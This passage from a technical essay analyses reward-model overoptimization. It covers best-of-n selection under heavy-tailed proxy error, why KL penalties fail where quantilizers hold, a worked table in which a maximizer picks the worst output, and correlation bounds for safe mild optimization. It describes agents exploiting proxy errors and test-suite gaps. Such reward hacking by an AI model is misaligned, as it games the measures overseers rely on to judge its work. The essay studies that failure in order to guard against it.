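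Gao and colleagues also say that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for models that are. The coding agents in *SpecBench* are much more capable, but *SpecBench* measures the gap between two test suites and doesn't provide a curve that could replace the earlier ones.

### When a limit on divergence doesn't help

Whether hard optimization improves the true reward depends largely on how common very large errors are. Gui and colleagues analyze this for best-of-n when true rewards are bounded and the errors are independent of them. With normally distributed errors, which are rarely extreme, the true reward keeps rising with n. With Laplace errors, whose tails are somewhat heavier, it levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually falls back to the average of the base distribution, because the highest-scoring answer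 is then the one with the largest positive error.

The outcome can be worse if the errors aren't independent of answer quality. When bad answers have the noisiest scores, the selected answer can be worse than the base average even if all the errors are normally distributed. The power company had a similar problem earlier, when its maximizer kept choosing schedules that relied on a poorly understood plant.

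Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), whose work Gui and colleagues cite, argue that a KL penalty doesn't solve the problem of heavy-tailed error. Suppose, for example, that the proxy overrates an answer by more than t points with probability 1/t². Answers overrated by more than a million points then have a probability of one in a trillion. An agent that raises their probability to one in a thousand gains at least 1,000 points of stated reward on average, at a divergence of about 0.02 nats, a tenth of the divergence of best-of-2. If the errors are independent of quality, the agent's answers are no better than before. With normal errors, the same divergence could raise the average error by at most 0.2 standard deviations.

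A quantilizer doesn't have this weakness because it limits each probability directly. In the example, the average overrating is 2 points under the base distribution, and a 0.1-quantilizer can raise it to at most 20 points.

Softer penalties also lose their protection quickly when designers relax them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the effect of proxy error grows exponentially as the penalty on divergence shrinks. This follows from the e^(λU) weighting described earlier, where λ is one divided by the penalty. Overrating an output by 1 point multiplies its probability by an extra factor of 7.4 if the penalty is 0.5, and by an extra factor of 55 if it is 0.25.

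*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the amount of caution to the problem. The method uses the reward scores to estimate how heavy the tail is, then selects boldly when it is light and cautiously when it is heavy. In tests on maths, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, this did better than a fixed amount of caution across a range of models. But the scores alone may be a poor guide to danger. When Gui and colleagues tried to predict where a cap on n would help, a simple measure of the spread of the top scores did no better than chance. Two reward models can produce the same spread even when one gives its top scores to correct answers and the other gives them to wrong ones.

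### How much a good correlation guarantees

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which it is a mistake to judge a proxy by how well it tracks the true objective on ordinary behaviour, as designers often do.

| Output | Base probability | Stated reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
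| Third | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.4 |

The correlation between the two rewards is 0.88 under the base distribution because the third output is rare. A maximizer always chooses the third output, which is the worst. We can calculate how the other methods would do from the same numbers.

| Method | Stated reward (U) | True reward (U*) |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| Best of 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
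| Best of 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 |
| Maximizer | 0.640 | 0.400 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0.624 | 0.800 |
| 0.5-quantilizer | 0.621 | 0.880 |

Best-of-n performs best at n = 4 and is worse than not selecting by n = 100. The 0.5-quantilizer has a C of only 0.019 and an N of +0.48. A designer looking only at the stated reward would hardly notice the difference between the worst method and the best.

Aouad and colleagues cite *Correlated Proxies* by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) among studies of the trade-off between reward and distance from a starting policy. For a quantilizer, we can calculate how much correlation is enough. Let ρ be the correlation between the stated and true scores under the base distribution, and let g be the quantilizer's gain in the stated score, in standard deviations. Its true average is certain to exceed the base average only if

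ρ > √(1 − g²q/(1 − q)).

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In the worst case, the true score tracks the stated score over most of the range, then drops among the top-ranked actions. The requirement for normally distributed stated scores is as follows.

| q | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 |
| 0.001 | 0.994 |

A correlation of 0.88 would therefore justify a q of 0.1 but not 0.01. A quantilizer with too small a q may still do well, but the correlation doesn't guarantee it. The designer can estimate the correlation ρ by carefully scoring a sample of ordinary actions, which is usually easier than finding out how an optimizer would exploit the proxy. But this estimate, like an estimate of k, can miss rare disasters.

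### Why the alignment tax is a different cost

The "alignment tax" usually refers to the ability a model loses through safety training, measured, for example, by a fall in its scores on maths or coding tests. These figures may not show how much performance is lost through mild optimization.

Suppose a model giving one answer per problem solves 70 percent of a set of coding problems before safety training and 68 percent afterwards. The tax is 2 points. It compares two different models, and its size depends on what the training did to the model's abilities. Now suppose the trained model scores 85 percent with best-of-100 and 80 percent with best-of-10. Searching less hard lowers the score by 5 points, which is C. The model is the same in both cases, and the size of the drop depends on how much better its best answers are than its ordinary ones. The tax can be negative, if the training happens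 to improve the model's coding, but C can't.

Safety training still affects mild optimization indirectly by changing the base distribution. If training halves k, the average harm of ordinary actions, a designer can halve q and keep the same limit on harm.

Restraint may also sacrifice less performance when the base model is more capable. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, optimized against the same proxy. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, so it had less to lose from a milder search. The two models' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, which suggests that using a better model doesn't make it safe to optimize a flawed objective harder.
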